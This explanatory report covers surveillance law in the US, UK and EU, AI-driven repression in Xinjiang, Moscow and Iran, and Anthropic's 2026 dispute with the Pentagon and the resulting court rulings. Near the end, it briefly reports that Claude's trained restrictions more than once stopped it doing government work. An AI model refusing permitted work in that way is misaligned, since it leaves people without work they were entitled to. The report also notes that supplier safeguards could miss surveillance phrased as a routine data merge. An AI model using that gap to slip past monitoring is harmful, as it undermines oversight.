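Six days before Section 702 lapsed, senior Republican senators Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley urged the administration to look for other ways of watching the same targets and, if necessary, to draft an executive order authorising the surveillance. The Congressional Research Service does not report whether anyone drafted one. Such an order would probably face a legal challenge if it tried to compel companies inside the United States to cooperate, because FISA normally governs electronic surveillance there.

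US presidents rely mostly on Executive Order 12333, which Ronald Reagan issued in 1981, for surveillance abroad. It covers much of what the intelligence agencies collect outside the country, for example from satellites and foreign networks. No court approves this collection, and a president can change the order without Congress. When agencies handle information about Americans, they follow rules that the attorney general has approved.

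Unlike Section 702, Executive Order 12333 permits bulk collection, so an agency can take everything on a cable without first choosing targets. In Executive Order 14086, issued in 2022, President Biden told agencies to prefer targeted collection and limited their use of bulk data to six purposes, including countering terrorism, espionage and cyberattacks. That limit is one of the few American rules that restrict what agencies do with data after they have it. However, the president can add purposes, and can keep them secret if publishing them would endanger national security. ODNI's annual report gives the number of Section 702 targets but no similar count of the people affected by collection under Order 12333.

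### Buying data without a warrant

Executive Order 12333 also allows agencies to collect "publicly available" information about Americans. Agencies have put commercially available information (personal data for sale) in this category because in principle anyone can buy it.

A panel of advisers to the director of national intelligence wrote the 2022 intelligence report on these purchases, and ODNI released it in June 2023. The panel found that the data was valuable for intelligence, but that it covered nearly everyone and was often as sensitive as material that agencies could once have obtained only by targeting someone for a reason. A buyer could use it to identify everyone who attended a protest, for instance. The panel observed that the government could never have ordered billions of people to carry tracking devices, yet smartphones had much the same effect. One of its main recommendations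 was that agencies catalogue what they were buying.

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) adopted a policy in 2024 that requires extra safeguards when intelligence agencies buy sensitive commercial data. The policy does not require a warrant, and it does not cover police departments or immigration officers outside the intelligence agencies.

The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would bar law enforcement and intelligence agencies from buying location and other personal records that they would otherwise need a court order to obtain. The House passed it by 219 votes to 199 in April 2024, but the Senate never voted on it, and Congress has still not enacted such a ban. The Biden administration objected that foreign governments and private companies could still buy the same data. That is a reason to restrict the brokers as well, but there is still a case for restricting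 agencies that can detain people based on the data.

The courts might eventually limit government purchases of location data themselves, since the Supreme Court did not rule on purchases in *Chatrie*. Jake Laperruque, a privacy advocate, compares buying the data to paying a landlord for a spare key instead of getting a warrant, Criminal Legal News reports. The comparison is strongest if the data belongs to the phone's owner as a home belongs to its tenant. The Court found that people reasonably see Google's location history as their own, partly because they use it as a kind of diary. Location data that a weather app sells to advertisers is less like a diary, but the phone's owner has probably agreed to even less than a Google user has.

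ICE argues that the Fourth Amendment does not apply because the data it buys carries an advertising number instead of a phone number. Laperruque and Ringrose call this argument spurious, since buyers can work out whose phone it is. The facts of *Chatrie* also count against ICE, because Google's first two sets of records had no names on them either. Laperruque and Ringrose doubt that judges will settle the issue soon. Agencies keep their purchases secret, and Chatrie's case was still unfinished seven years after the robbery.

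### Is mass surveillance of Americans already illegal?

During the dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, wrote that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he described as illegal. Dario Amodei argued that where such surveillance is legal, this is only because the law has not caught up with AI. Each describes some practices correctly:

| Practice | Legal position | Who is right? |
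|---|---|---|
| Tapping Americans' calls at home with no court order | A crime, with narrow exceptions | Parnell |
| Making a company list every phone at a protest | A search that normally needs a warrant | Parnell |
| Keeping files on Americans only because of their politics | The Privacy Act generally forbids it, with an exception for law enforcement | Mostly Parnell |
| Buying phone locations for a whole city | No general federal ban, and no Supreme Court ruling | Amodei |
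| Using AI to join records an agency holds lawfully | Few limits, mostly in agencies' own rules | Amodei |
| Searching Section 702 messages for an American | Legal without a warrant | Neither, quite |

The last practice fits neither claim. It remains legal because Congress has repeatedly debated it without agreeing to stop it, not because the law is behind the technology.

The Pentagon's intelligence staff may collect information about Americans only for an authorised mission, such as counter-intelligence, and a 19th-century law restricts the use of troops as police. A plan to keep a file on every American would probably break the department's rules even if the department bought each record legally. But the Pentagon can rewrite many of those rules with the attorney general's approval, and even under the current ones, a search for foreign agents could cover a very large number of innocent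 people. It is therefore more accurate to say that current policy restricts surveillance built from purchased data than to call it illegal.

### Britain's bulk warrants

In Britain, the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 explicitly lets the intelligence agencies intercept communications in bulk, mainly those of people overseas. A minister must sign a warrant, and a judicial commissioner, who is a current or former senior judge, must approve it. The warrant lasts six months and lists the purposes for which analysts may examine the material.

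The Act also regulates what Americans call commercially available information. A "bulk personal dataset" is one in which most people are of no intelligence interest, and an agency needs a warrant to keep and examine one, however it got the data. If MI5 bought the phone locations of everyone in Leeds, it would generally need a minister and a judge to agree before its analysts could search them, while the NSA would need neither to agree. In 2024 Parliament relaxed the rules for data in which people have little or no expectation of privacy. A commissioner can approve a whole category of these datasets, and the agency can then add datasets to it.

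Approval by both a minister and a judge is little use if the agency misleads them. In 2023 a British tribunal found that MI5 had broken the rules on storing and deleting data for years, and that the Home Office had approved warrants without asking enough about it. The rules on bulk datasets apply only to the intelligence agencies, so police in London don't need a bulk warrant to scan three million faces.

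### The EU's limits on live facial recognition

The European Union's AI Act regulates how governments use AI as well as how they get data. Since February 2025 it has banned police from using live biometric identification in public places, with three exceptions. They may still use it to search for missing people and victims of crimes such as kidnapping, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a foreseeable terrorist attack, and to locate suspects in serious crimes that the Act lists and that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

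A country must pass its own law before using these exceptions. A judge or an independent authority must approve each use, though in an emergency police can start scanning and apply within 24 hours. London's practice of putting people on a watchlist to check whether they are complying with court conditions would probably not qualify. The Act also prohibits anyone from building face databases by indiscriminately copying pictures from the internet or security cameras.

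The rules are weaker for searches of recorded video than for live identification, although these searches can reveal just as much about who attended a demonstration. Police will need approval within 48 hours for many of these searches, but not for the first attempt to identify a suspect. That requirement was due to take effect in August 2026, but in May negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone it to December 2027, along with most other duties for high-risk AI. The ban on live identification stayed in force.

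The EU's AI Act does not apply to AI that governments use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. This exclusion was hard to avoid because the EU's treaties leave national security to its members, but it exempts the agencies most able to watch whole populations. The Act does apply if police use the same software for ordinary crime, so its reach depends heavily on what a government labels national security. Other EU law still limits governments when they force phone companies to keep or hand over customers' data, even for national security.

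### What foreigners get

Protection under American law depends mostly on citizenship and residence. The warrant that reformers want for Section 702 searches would cover only Americans, so the FBI could still search for a German's messages without one. Executive Order 14086 does require privacy safeguards for people of every nationality. It also lets people from approved countries, which are mostly European and do not include Iraq, complain to a review body. That body tells them only that either the review found no violation or the government has fixed one, without revealing whether the United States watched them.

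In Britain, a person's protection depends mainly on where they are. Analysts generally need a separate, targeted warrant to pick out and read the intercepted messages of someone in the country, a rule that covers a French tourist in London but not a British citizen in Paris. But in 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that people abroad can invoke the right to privacy if British agencies intercept their messages in Britain.

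The EU AI Act's limits on live facial recognition protect everyone in a public place in the EU, including tourists and people without residence papers. The Act excludes military uses, so it does not protect people outside Europe when a member state's army uses AI to identify them as targets.

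## Surveillance where no independent body can ask questions

Legal limits on surveillance depend on people who can enforce them against the government, such as a judge who refuses a warrant or a legislator who publishes the number of searches. China, Russia and Iran have constitutions and courts, and their governments usually claim some legal basis for watching people. But in all three countries the authorities have gone further than the law they cite allows, and the people affected could do very little about it.

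### The Xinjiang platform

Most of China's roughly 11 million Uyghurs, a mainly Muslim people, live in the north-western region of Xinjiang. Rioters there killed nearly 200 people in 2009, and Uyghur attackers killed dozens more in several Chinese cities from 2013 onwards. The government responded with a campaign against terrorism and extremism in which it sent up to a million people to camps. To help choose whom to send, it used the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), which combines data from different sources. The system came from CETC, a state-owned military contractor. The regional police manage the platform, and the Communist Party's security officials in Xinjiang told them how to act on its results.

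Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) explains that the platform links its records to each person's identity-card number. Its inputs include face-recognition cameras, electricity use, parcel deliveries and the identity-card swipes required of drivers at petrol stations. Some checkpoint gates also read the identifying numbers of people's phones without their knowledge. Officials collect the rest in person. Since 2014 the region has sent 200,000 of them on regular visits to households, and an app prompts them for details such as blood type and height.

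When the platform flagged something as abnormal, it sent an officer to investigate. Triggers included buying petrol for a car registered to someone else, using an unusual amount of electricity at home, having a phone that dropped off the network and staying abroad for a long time. Some people attracted attention only because a relative had a new phone number. Officers also had to record whether people used any of 51 internet tools deemed suspicious, including WhatsApp. When the platform flagged someone at a checkpoint, the app could instruct officers to collect information, hold the person for questioning or arrest them immediately.

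How much of this is AI is disputed. James Mulvenon, an American expert on Chinese documents, told the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) that the platform replaces human judgement with AI. Human Rights Watch found that much of it seemed to run on simple if-then rules, and Sania and colleagues agree. Both descriptions may be partly right, since the cameras use AI to recognise people while simple rules determine what counts as suspicious. No outsider has examined the central system. Better AI would probably not have protected many people, because officials could still use an accurate record of a phone call or a tank of petrol as a reason to detain someone.

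A leaked police bulletin shows that the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang during about a week in June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them to camps and formally arrested 706, together about two-thirds of the total. They put another 2,096 under preventive surveillance, according to The Irish Times' *China Cables*, and 5,508 cases were still pending, sometimes because officers could not find the person. Excluding the pending cases, 87% were detained. A flag in Xinjiang thus usually led to detention, whereas an alert in London leads to a conversation with an officer. The camp manual set a minimum stay of one year.

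Human Rights Watch's *China Big Data Program Targets Xinjiang’s Muslims* (2020) analyses a leaked list of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu, a prefecture in Xinjiang. The reasons for detention included studying the Quran without permission, repeatedly switching off a phone and being born after 1980. Officials cited terrorism or extremism for about 10% of the detainees, but accused none of them of violence. About four-fifths of that group were detained because of a connection to someone else. Officials accused the remaining 40 or so people, about 2% of the list, of downloading or sharing extremist material themselves.

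China justifies the platform as counter-terrorism, but Chinese law allows police to search a phone only when investigating a particular crime. The constitution requires a prosecutor or court to approve every arrest, and Human Rights Watch found no sign that either took part in sending people to the camps. The government calls the camps vocational training centres, which lets it deny that anyone there was under arrest. It called the leaked files "pure fabrication" and credits its policies with ending terrorist attacks in the region.

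People in Xinjiang have no formal way to see or correct their records. A man Human Rights Watch calls Alim learned he was on a list when an alarm sounded as he entered a shopping centre. Police advised him to stay out of public places and told him they updated the list every day.

### How the platform became known

Human Rights Watch first described the platform in February 2018, using the authorities' procurement notices. It had also obtained a copy of the police app, which Cure53, a security company in Berlin, reverse engineered. The researchers had no password, so they could not see real people's records, but they could recreate many of the screens and read the menus in the code. They could therefore learn what tasks the platform gave officers, but not how often officers carried them out.

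Some of those numbers came from the leaked files. ICIJ published the 2017 bulletins in 2019, after experts checked their format and language against other classified Chinese documents. Radio Free Asia, a US-funded broadcaster, received the Aksu list from an anonymous source. One entry listed four calls from a foreign number, with their length in seconds, as the reason for a woman's detention. When Human Rights Watch called the number, the woman's sister answered.

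This is unusually good evidence about a secret system, and in some respects outsiders know more about the platform's technology than about Flock's cameras in the United States. But most of the evidence dates from 2016 to 2018 and covers particular places and weeks. In December 2019, Chinese officials announced that everyone in the centres had "graduated". The platform appears to have remained in use afterwards, and Sania and colleagues include it among systems that are still expanding. A procurement document from January 2020 also shows CETC building a similar system for about $43 million in Yinchuan, the capital of Ningxia, another region with a large Muslim minority.

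### Language models and exports

Officials' overwork gave some people in Xinjiang a little protection. One official told Human Rights Watch that his colleagues could not finish their checks if they took them seriously. Over time, they often asked leading questions, such as whether a missing farmer had just been in his fields, and entered the answer they wanted. Language models could weaken this protection, because fatigue does not limit how many reports software can read and compare with other records.

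*The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, examines how China already uses language models for surveillance and censorship. A CNN article on the report, which Longterm Wiki reproduces, mentions tools for predicting demonstrations and monitoring prison inmates' moods. OECD's *China's AI-Driven Censorship and Surveillance Target Human Rights* (2025) adds that AI helps courts with sentencing recommendations. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that it had banned a user, apparently linked to the Chinese government, who had asked ChatGPT to help plan a system for tracking the travel of Uyghurs and others considered high-risk. OpenAI could not confirm that anyone built the system.

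Some of the technology on sale probably does less than its makers promise. *The Chinese AI police tech aimed at physical, psychological and emotional states* (Zhang, 2026) reports that companies at a police exhibition in Beijing said their cameras could measure a suspect's vital signs and even "core motivation". Software can estimate a pulse from video, but no accepted method can read a motive from a face. Such a camera could still do harm, because a suspect would have no way to challenge its result. *How to catch a baddie* (Tay, 2026) describes a robot dog that fires a net at anyone who raises a knife in front of it. The robot responds on its own to more than 200 situations, so it meets the definition of an autonomous weapon, although a net rarely kills.

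The official magazine article *AI-empowered safety* (蔺, 2026) calls AI a main driver of China's growing safety and reports that criminal cases fell by 12.8% in 2025. The fall may be real, but a national total doesn't show how much of it is due to AI rather than to changes in policing or in how police record crime. *The Future of China's Internal Security Apparatus* (Mei, 2026), a report for the American think tank RAND, says that relying on AI might also create new vulnerabilities for the Party. One may be unreliable data, since the officials in Xinjiang who rushed through their checks were filling the database with falsely reassuring records.

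A law on ethnic unity that took effect in July 2026 may add to the demand for AI surveillance. It forbids parents from teaching their children ideas "not conducive to" ethnic unity. *AI and The Ethnic Unity Law* (Lopez and Ottinger, 2026) argues that only AI could provide the labour to enforce such a broad law, but this is a prediction about how the law will be enforced.

China also sells surveillance technology abroad. *Chinese Surveillance and AI* (Schneier, 2025) quotes an article that calls China the world's largest exporter of AI-powered surveillance technology. The economist Martin Beraja and colleagues found in 2023 that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than strong democracies to buy Chinese face recognition, especially in years of unrest. This suggests that buyers often want it for political control as well as for fighting ordinary crime.

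### Moscow's cameras and one protester

Moscow's city government installed live face recognition on more than 3,000 cameras in 2017. By 2022 it had more than 220,000 such cameras, and the police and the Federal Security Service had access to those in the metro. On 23 August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode the metro with a life-size cardboard figure of the jailed activist Konstantin Kotov holding a protest banner. Police found pictures of Glukhin on a public Telegram channel and identified him within two days. A week after the protest they arrested him in the metro. He said they told him its cameras had recognised him. A court fined him 20,000 roubles, about €283, for failing to give notice of a demonstration with a "quickly (de)assembled object".

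Glukhin had to persuade the judges that police had used face recognition, because Russian law did not require them to record its use or tell him about it. The European Court of Human Rights, in *Case of Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), accepted his account because police had identified him very quickly, nobody had offered another explanation, and the government had defended itself by citing the decree on metro cameras. OVD-Info, a Russian human rights group, had found the same lack of records in other protesters' cases, where an officer's report would state only that he had "identified" someone in a video.

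The government cited several laws as its authority. The court rejected one, on police search operations, because it applied only to crimes and Glukhin's offence was administrative. It accepted that other laws gave the police some basis, but strongly doubted their quality. Those laws allowed police to process biometric data for any offence, however minor, and the government could not point to any procedure for authorising or supervising it. The judges ruled unanimously that Russia had violated Glukhin's privacy and his freedom of expression, and awarded him €9,800 in damages plus €6,400 in costs.

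The judgment changed little in Russia, which had left the European Convention on Human Rights ten months earlier. Russia remained legally responsible for what it had done as a member, but a Russian law of June 2022 barred officials from carrying out the court's newer rulings. Sania and colleagues report that Russia's 2022 law on biometric data exempts law enforcement and security agencies from its limits. They also cite reports that by 2022 police had detained 141 people for taking part in protests after the metro system identified them. Police arrested some former protesters shortly before major holidays, although they had not protested again.

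Glukhin's case may have more influence in countries that still belong to the convention, including Britain. The court held that governments need detailed rules and strong safeguards for face recognition, especially for live systems, but it did not forbid the technology. A British protester can ask a judge to apply that reasoning and expect the police to obey the ruling.

### Iran's dress rules

Iranian law requires women to cover their hair in public. After Mahsa Amini died in the custody of the morality police in September 2022, many women stopped complying, and the police turned to cameras. They announced in June 2023 that they had sent almost a million text messages warning that cameras had caught a woman in a car without a headscarf. They had also impounded about 2,000 cars and sent more than 4,000 repeat cases to the courts. Some of Iran's equipment comes from Tiandy, a Chinese company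 that, according to the research firm IPVM, has sold to the police and the Revolutionary Guards.

The UN Human Rights Council set up a fact-finding mission after the protests over Amini's death. Its March 2025 report describes Nazer, an app through which police and approved members of the public can report a woman for not wearing a headscarf in a car. The user enters the number plate, place and time, and the owner receives a text threatening to impound the car. In 2024 the authorities extended the app to taxis, buses and ambulances. The mission also reported drones over Tehran and face recognition at the entrance to a university there.

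The penal code punishes a woman who appears in public without a hijab with up to two months in prison or a fine, but it does not mention taking away a car. Parliament passed a much harsher law that would have expanded electronic enforcement, but the government postponed it in December 2024. By then, the police had been using cameras to enforce the rules for more than a year and a half.

Unlike most people in this account, Iranian women often learn within minutes that someone has flagged them, because the message is meant to frighten them. But they have little chance to contest the accusation. The message goes to the car's owner, who may be a father or brother, and an accusation on Nazer may rest on one stranger's report. Amnesty International reported in 2024 that women usually recovered their cars by queuing at police offices, paying fees and signing a promise to cover their hair. A driver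 who was wearing a scarf has to argue her case to the police who accused her.

These findings predate the 2026 war, so they do not show how Iran has used the cameras or the app since. The nearest precedent is the shorter war of June 2025. Iranian police said afterwards that they had arrested 21,000 suspects during its 12 days, and credited a 41% rise in calls from the public. This suggests that the arrests relied more on informers than on AI. However, a system that tracks down the cars of women with uncovered hair can also be used to find protesters' or suspected spies' cars.

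### Do democracies differ in kind?

Sania and colleagues found that the features that make AI systems useful for repression do not vary greatly with the type of government, though they had expected them to. American police enter vague reasons for searching Flock's cameras, which makes the search logs nearly useless for audits, and Britain has regulated live face recognition with a patchwork of recommendations. Sania and colleagues conclude that choices about design and use matter in every country, and that the type of government does not determine the outcome.

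The first half of that conclusion is well supported, but their method cannot establish the second. They looked for features that enable abuse and left those that restrain it for later research, so they would have found similar risks almost anywhere, even where safeguards differed. They also compared six very different systems without weighing their scale or effects.

The paper's cases give some support to the usual reply that courts, elections and a free press make the difference. After tests revealed bias, Amsterdam abandoned an algorithm for detecting welfare fraud, the only one of the six systems that officials formally shut down. Outside researchers evaluated that algorithm and London's face recognition. In the United States, reporters exposed the Border Patrol programme, and ATF dropped Webloc after two members of Congress objected. By contrast, Human Rights Watch had to conceal the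 exact source of the Aksu list from Xinjiang to protect the person who leaked it.

People can learn little from written safeguards alone, as Hong Kong shows. Its police switched on face recognition across their camera network in November 2026. *Hong Kong’s AI-powered surveillance camera network also safeguards national security* (Zhao, 2026), an article in Chinese state media, reports that they promised to delete personal data within six months and have officers review every match. British police make similar promises, but an opposition politician or newspaper in London can accuse them of breaking those promises. Hong Kong has jailed many of the people who used to do this.

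For people living in them, democracies seem to differ in kind from other states, provided somebody finds out about the system. The difference is much smaller for people abroad. The al-Rawi family, for example, received a two-line letter from a democratic government. Israel has competitive elections and courts that rule against the government, but the Gazans on Lavender's list could not vote in those elections, and nobody told them they were on the list.

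The institutions can also weaken while the cameras stay in place. In 2019 Glukhin had a lawyer, a hearing and an appeal, and he could still take his case to the European Court of Human Rights. Russia ended that last option in 2022 but kept the camera network. A democracy that builds a similar network is relying on its courts and press to stay independent for as long as the network exists.

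## Whether a supplier can limit what a government does with its AI

Courts and newspapers usually find out about a surveillance system after a government has built it. A company that supplies the AI can object earlier. It can refuse to sell, or sell under a usage policy, which lists uses the customer agrees to avoid. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in 2026 is the fullest test of such limits so far. Anthropic refused to drop two restrictions, and the government tried to cut it off from all defence work.

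### The demand for "any lawful use"

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon had special versions called Claude Gov. The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling by Judge Rita Lin, details this history. Anthropic had already relaxed its usage policy to let the Pentagon use Claude for offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but it prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare throughout. The Pentagon did not treat these prohibitions as a danger at the time. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 an agreement worth up to $200 million.

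That autumn the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept an "any lawful use" clause, which lets a government use a supplier's AI for any purpose the law does not forbid. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put this clause into every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two prohibitions.

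Both of Anthropic's exceptions were fairly narrow. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, supports using AI for lawful foreign intelligence, so the surveillance exception protected only Americans. He also calls partly autonomous weapons like those in Ukraine vital, and writes that fully autonomous ones may eventually be needed too. Neither exception kept Claude out of Maven, where officers approve the targets. If Anthropic had gotten everything it asked for, the exceptions would have protected families like the al-Rawis only from weapons that ran on Claude and attacked without human approval.

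### From the meeting to the ban

From December, Amodei and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, exchanged emails and draft contract language. On 3 January American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. An Anthropic executive then asked a contractor about Claude's part in a military operation. Media reports identified the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the Maduro raid, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use of Claude, but Michael later cited the executive's question as a reason to distrust the company.

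Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. By Anthropic's account, which the government did not dispute in court, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". But he said other suppliers had never raised them, and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs.

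Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He pointed out that the two threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have barred a firm that sewed army uniforms from using Claude to answer customers' emails. Within hours OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. The war with Iran began the following day, while Claude was still part of Maven.

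Negotiations continued even then. On 2 March Michael wrote a four-page memo that called Anthropic an "unacceptable national security threat". On 4 March, the day Anthropic received formal notice of its designation, he emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft: "I think we are very close here." They did not reach a deal, and on 9 March Anthropic sued.

### What OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted

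OpenAI published parts of its contract with the Pentagon on 28 February. The contract allows the Pentagon to use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, but not to independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. This restriction is weaker than Anthropic's, because the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not require a person to approve each attack. OpenAI says the contract refers to the rules as they stood when it was signed, so that a later change in policy would not loosen the restriction.

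The first published text on surveillance mostly restated existing law. Within days, after criticism, OpenAI announced an amendment that bars intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including with purchased personal data. This answers one of Amodei's main objections. However, the words "intentional" and "deliberate" leave room to argue over whether the amendment bars an analyst from searching a whole city's phone records for one foreign agent.

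OpenAI also kept more technical control. It said its models would run only in the cloud, with its own safeguards and security-cleared employees involved, so that it could check whether the Pentagon was respecting the limits. Amodei called the agreed safeguards "safety theater" in a message to his staff that later leaked. The safeguards could probably catch a plainly worded request to track protesters, but surveillance would be harder to recognise in a request to merge two tables of addresses, because a benefits audit can involve a request that looks much the same.

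Google has not published its contract. The Information reported in April 2026 that the contract allowed classified use for any lawful government purpose. According to the reported text, the AI is not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but Google has no right to veto lawful operations. Axios had reported in February that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, accepted the "all lawful use" standard for classified systems. The text of xAI's contract does not seem to be public.

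| Supplier | Limit on surveillance | Limit on autonomous weapons | How the supplier can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, which refused the clause | No mass surveillance of Americans | No lethal autonomous warfare | No direct view of how the Pentagon uses Claude |
| OpenAI | No deliberate surveillance of Americans, even with purchased data | No independent control of weapons where existing rules require a human | Its own safeguards and cleared staff |
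| Google, as reported | Not intended for domestic mass surveillance | Not intended without appropriate human oversight | Not public, and no veto |
| xAI, as reported | None made public | None made public | Not public |

OpenAI's deal shows that the Pentagon would accept some written limits, at least when they closely followed its own policies. The Pentagon and Anthropic may therefore have disagreed less about what the military would do than about who would make the final decision. NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the Pentagon did not intend to use Claude for either disputed purpose.

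### Who should decide

The Pentagon's best argument is that elected officials should decide which lawful uses of AI the military can make, rather than unelected executives such as Amodei. If suppliers could forbid lawful uses, the military's options would depend on the opinions of a few executives and might change with each new contract. This would matter most in an emergency. According to a court declaration by Michael, Anthropic proposed in December that officials call the company in real time when they needed an exception. A commander facing an attack can't be expected to wait for the company's answer. Thayer (2026), writing for a think tank allied with the administration, similarly argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling in Anthropic PBC* that the military needs certainty from a supplier it depends on.

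This argument is weaker than it appears, because the Pentagon's own lawyers usually decide what is lawful, often in secret. A usage policy also restricts only what the military does with one company's product, and Hegseth himself said that he had many other suppliers. But if all the leading suppliers refused the same use, they could block something that Congress had permitted.

Anthropic had separate reasons for its two exceptions. Its objection to autonomous weapons was mainly about engineering. Amodei wrote that current models are "simply not reliable enough" to select and attack targets alone. An aircraft engine maker can reasonably refuse to approve an engine for conditions it can't withstand, and this doesn't give the company control over military operations. The Pentagon could reply that it tests weapons itself and that senior officials review autonomous ones. A fair compromise might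 have been an exception that ended once a model passed agreed tests. Amodei says the Pentagon did not take up his offer of joint research on reliability.

He objected to surveillance because he thought the law was out of date, and a company has less authority on that question. It knows how easily a model can combine purchased records, but it is no better placed than other citizens to decide how much privacy Americans should have. Anthropic also had a technical concern that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

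Both sides accepted that Anthropic could decline the contract and that the Pentagon could buy from someone else. The lawsuits were about what the government did beyond that.

### Judge Lin's ruling

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two statutes, and different courts review designations under each. Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, heard Anthropic's challenges to the designation under the older statute, Section 3252, and to the wider bans. She temporarily blocked all three measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim on 27 August.

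Lin's main finding was that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism. In his announcement, Hegseth accused the company of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling". In his memo, Michael attributed the rise in risk partly to Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin also found it hard to reconcile a real fear of sabotage with Michael's email about being close to a deal, or with the government's later interest in Anthropic's new model, Mythos.

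Separately, she found that Section 3252 did not apply to Anthropic, because it concerns the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. In her view, the law was aimed at covert acts, and Anthropic had stated its conditions openly. The Pentagon had also broken its own rules, which require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating the contract. The government conceded that no statute let Hegseth ban contractors from all dealings with Anthropic.

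The ruling also describes what a supplier can control after delivery. Michael warned in his memo that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, but the government produced no evidence that this was possible and stopped relying on the claim. Anthropic cannot read the Pentagon's prompts, or alter or shut down a model once it is on the Pentagon's systems. To change anything, it must train a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before using.

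Lin therefore described the usage policy as "a purely contractual limit" that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing. This helped the company in court, because it couldn't easily sabotage a system it had no access to. But the restrictions also protected Americans less than the dispute implied. If an analyst had used Claude to compile profiles of a million people, Anthropic would not have seen it. Claude Gov gives each prompt a risk score, but the company can't see the scores either.

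Anthropic could have learned of a breach only from a contractor, a leak or a newspaper. The only time it is known to have asked a contractor about a military use, the Pentagon held that against it.

### How the appeals court read "manipulate"

The other designation relied on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and challenges under that law go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. In April the court refused to suspend the designation. It weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference with the military's AI supply in wartime, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September the court upheld the exclusion by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

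The difference between the statutes explains part of the difference between the rulings:

| | Section 3252 | 2018 act |
|---|---|---|
| Who might interfere | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add functions or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Ruling | Anthropic does not fit the definition | Anthropic fits it, by two votes to one |

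Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, gave the 2018 act's words their dictionary meanings. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis from a technology industry group that supported Anthropic in the case, quotes the definitions. To manipulate is "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control", and to deny is "to decline to grant or allow". Under these definitions, a company that trains its model to refuse a task is controlling the product to deny a use of it. The majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but held that the definition depends on what a company does, not why.

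Lin had looked at deployed models, which Anthropic cannot access or change. Katsas and Rao also differed from her in relying on training, through which Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude. The majority noted that such restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing government work. In one known case, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version. The majority reasoned that the military will need new versions, and that Anthropic shapes each one.

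Both descriptions of the technology can be correct. As far as the record shows, the Pentagon's versions had no built-in restriction enforcing the two disputed limits, but Anthropic could have tried to train one into a later model, and the Pentagon's tests might have missed it. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Rao called the model "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May. However, the government had conceded in Lin's court that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model, so this concern applies equally to the companies that replace Anthropic.

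The courts disagreed about free speech. The D.C. Circuit held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions. The timing gives this some support, since on 24 February, two days before Amodei's public statement, Hegseth threatened the designation if the company refused the term. But the dispute had been in the news for weeks by then. Lin also had good reason to doubt that the contract was the whole cause. The government told her that it would have feared secret changes to Claude whatever the contract allowed, so on its account, signing would not have removed the risk.

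### Judge Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson concluded that "otherwise manipulate" must mean something subversive and deceptive, because the same list includes sabotage and maliciously adding unwanted functions. On her reading, the act does not cover a supplier's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes.

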